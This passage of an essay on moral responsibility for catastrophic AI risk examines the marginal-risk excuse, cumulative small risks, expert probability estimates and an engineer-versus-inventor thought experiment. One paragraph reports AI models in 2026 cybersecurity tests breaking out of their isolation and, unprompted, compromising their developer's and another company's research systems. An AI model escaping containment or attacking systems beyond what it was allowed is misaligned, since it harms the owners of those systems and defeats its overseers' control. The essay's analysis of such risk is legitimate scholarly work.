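But a company that joins for this reason has to judge its own carefulness, and three rivals could each sincerely believe that they are the careful one. To compare themselves accurately, they would need information about one another's precautions, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which of its commitments about competitors apply. The defence also does not justify relaxing safeguards when rivals relax theirs. If doing so cut a company's chance of making a system safe from 40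 per cent to 15, the company would be adding to the risk it joined to reduce.

An engineer cannot justify her work by her employer's defence alone. She has to show either that she makes her employer's systems safer than her replacement would, or that her employer's success makes the world safer and that she contributes to that success. She will struggle to show either if she claims to be easily replaceable.

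### Many small steps

A rule that limits only marginal risk can also allow a large total increase in risk. Suppose any company may release a system that adds no more than one percentage point to the existing risk. If ten companies each add a point in the same month, the risk rises by ten points without anyone breaking the rule. A company whose next system would add three points can release it as three smaller improvements, because each is measured against the level of risk after the previous one.

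Small risks add up, as they did with Parfit's nuclear components. OpenAI's condition is that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but several changes that each meet it could together increase the risk meaningfully unless somebody keeps a running total. Anthropic's reports are better suited to this problem because they assess the absolute risk every three to six months. However, Anthropic's policy sets no level of total risk at which the company must stop, except in the two situations in which it promises to delay.

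A limit on the total risk would solve the problem in principle. Governments would first need to agree on how large the risk already was, and then divide the permitted risk between companies, much as they divide a fishing quota.

### How high experts think the risk is

The most detailed recent estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions specific to AI. Five remained above 10 per cent even with practical precautions, and all 24 were above 5 per cent.

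The study's definition of a catastrophe includes events that cause more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack could qualify through financial losses alone, so we can't read the study's figures as probabilities of extinction. We also can't add them together, because one disaster could fall under several headings. For example, an AI system that helped somebody design a biological weapon might count both as a dangerous capability and as a use of AI for weapons.

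The other well-known figures concern different events and periods.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher (2023) | AI turns out to be catastrophic | 20% | Personal judgment |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% | Personal judgment |
| Researchers at leading AI conferences (2023) | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task | 38% of respondents said at least 10% | Survey |
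| Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI causes human extinction this century | About 3% | Forecasting tournament |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel (2025) | Dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe by late 2030 | 21.5% | Average over a Delphi panel |

Scher and colleagues report the first three, and Saeri and colleagues mention the tournament. All of them are opinions, as Evan Hubinger's estimate was. Saeri and colleagues say that their averages summarise expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The average for dangerous capabilities has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent. This interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, and the true risk could easily lie outside it.

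Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) write in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of an existential catastrophe, but that people generally agree it is above zero. They argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the danger. Their argument rests on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm.

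Researchers' and developers' opinions about the risk of an AI catastrophe are more useful for judging blame than for measuring danger. A developer who thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a civilisational catastrophe cannot plead ignorance and needs to justify carrying on. But the argument from marginal risk depends on how much the risk would change if there were one fewer developer. These estimates cover only the total risk, so even a reliable one would not show that any particular company adds little to it.

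### One technique or separate mistakes

How much risk one developer adds depends partly on whether its system would fail for the same reason as everyone else's. Scher and colleagues think the main danger comes from the method that all the leading companies use. An automatic training process determines an AI system's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, instead of engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can say with any certainty why the resulting system made a particular choice, or adjust the weights by hand to give it a particular goal. If this method tends to produce systems that turn against people, most companies' systems will probably do so, and removing one company will hardly change the risk.

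The people most worried about the method AI developers share provide the best support for the excuse that one developer makes no difference, because they argue that the danger doesn't depend on any single company. But they conclude from this that the United States and China should lead a worldwide halt.

Other dangers depend much more on what each company does. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models broke through the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had instructed them to attack it. OpenAI responded with stronger isolation and more monitoring, which it estimates uses about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitors. A company with better containment might have prevented the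 incident, and each additional company that runs such tests adds another chance for containment to fail. The risk of a model being stolen also depends largely on its owner's security. The risk from misuse depends partly on other companies, because a second unprotected system adds less danger if the first already gives criminals all the help they need.

Competition can make a company's contribution to the risk larger than the risk from its own system. The panel in Saeri and colleagues' study rated competitive dynamics as one of the two most severe risks, with a 16.6 per cent probability of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study describes this risk as a race in which developers rush and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Anthropic's concern that the least careful developers would set the pace depends on companies responding to one another. If they do, a company can't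 work out its marginal risk by treating its rivals' behaviour as fixed, because its own behaviour affects theirs.

It also matters whether the companies might still stop. On Nefsky's account, one person's or company's work is superfluous only if a shortage of such work could no longer prevent a catastrophe. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. It has since called for "collective action among frontier labs", together with government measures, to control the pace of development. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' precautions if they can all show that they have contained the risk. A halt may still be unlikely, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. But the excuse requires that a halt be ruled out, which is hard to maintain when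 companies say they would hold back if others did.

A single country or company could make some difference by stopping. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. Whether that would lower the risk depends on what people do with the time, and on whether the company that takes the lead is more or less careful.

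### A replaceable engineer and an inventor

The positions lead to different conclusions about two people. The first is an engineer who maintains the software that one of three laboratories uses to train its most advanced model. If she left, somebody equally good would take over within a month. The second is an inventor who published a new training method ten years ago and has since left the field. All three laboratories now depend on her method, but without her, somebody else would have published it two years later.

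Suppose the method has a flaw with a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, and each laboratory is equally likely to finish first. If the flaw is fatal, the first laboratory to finish will cause the catastrophe.

| Position | The engineer | The inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Only a harm that happens has contributors | She has contributed to no catastrophe yet, but has a 3.3% chance of being one of its causes | She has contributed to none yet, but has a 10% chance |
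| A non-superfluous act could help to cause a harm | Her work could help, as long as the laboratories might still stop for lack of such work | Her publication could help, if it was still open whether anyone would publish such a method |
| A level of risk can have contributors | She is a cause of the 10% risk through one laboratory | She is a cause of it through all three |
| Only raising the probability counts | She adds almost nothing | She adds whatever difference the two years made |
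| Exposing people to a risk can wrong them | She takes part in exposing them | She helped to make it possible, but may not have known |

The engineer can reduce her chance of being a cause of the catastrophe by resigning, unless the work she has already done would be enough to make her one. The inventor's chance is three times as large, but she cannot reduce it because the laboratories already have her method. Judging people by this chance therefore gives the engineer a reason to resign, but it could only have given the inventor a reason not to publish ten years ago.

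On the view that only probabilities matter, the inventor's contribution depends on what safety researchers would have done with the two years. She added nothing by publishing early if they would have made no progress, but if they would have reduced the danger from 10 per cent to 8, she added two percentage points, far more than one replaceable engineer is likely to add. Hinton's guess that he brought things forward by only a week or two would be a good defence on this view but a weak one on the others, since the laboratories used his ideas and not those of whoever would have come next.

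The inventor could even have lowered the risk. If each of the three laboratories would otherwise have used a different technique with a separate 10 per cent danger, the total risk would have been 27.1 per cent. By giving them all the same method, she reduced it to 10 per cent, but she is also a cause of the whole 10 per cent that remains. She resembles the doctor whose drug makes death less likely but kills the patient through a rare reaction. If the method proves fatal, she will have helped to kill everyone, but it would be unfair to blame her for publishing something that made everyone safer, at least if she had good reason to expect that it would.

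The inventor may be less to blame than the engineer even if she contributed more and her method made things worse. Ten years ago, she may have had no reason to think that anyone would build a dangerous system with her method. She also had no control over whether the laboratories adopted it, and another researcher may have published an equally dangerous method that nobody used. The engineer has seen the experts' estimates and knows what her employer is building. If she stays because she doesn't care, Demirtas can blame her for her indifference, however little she contributes. The inventor's ignorance may excuse her completely, but she has no such excuse if she foresaw the danger and published to advance her career.

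Saeri and colleagues' expert panel assigned most of the responsibility to institutions, namely the developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study counted an actor as responsible partly because it had the power to address a risk and partly because the harm would go ahead if it failed to act. By those standards, a replaceable engineer has little responsibility, and the inventor has little control over what the laboratories do now. But both can still speak publicly, and the inventor's reputation may give her more influence than a current employee has. If she could lower the risk by a percentage point by campaigning for a halt, with little sacrifice, then under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula she would bear about a point of blame for staying silent, even though she stopped working on AI years ago.
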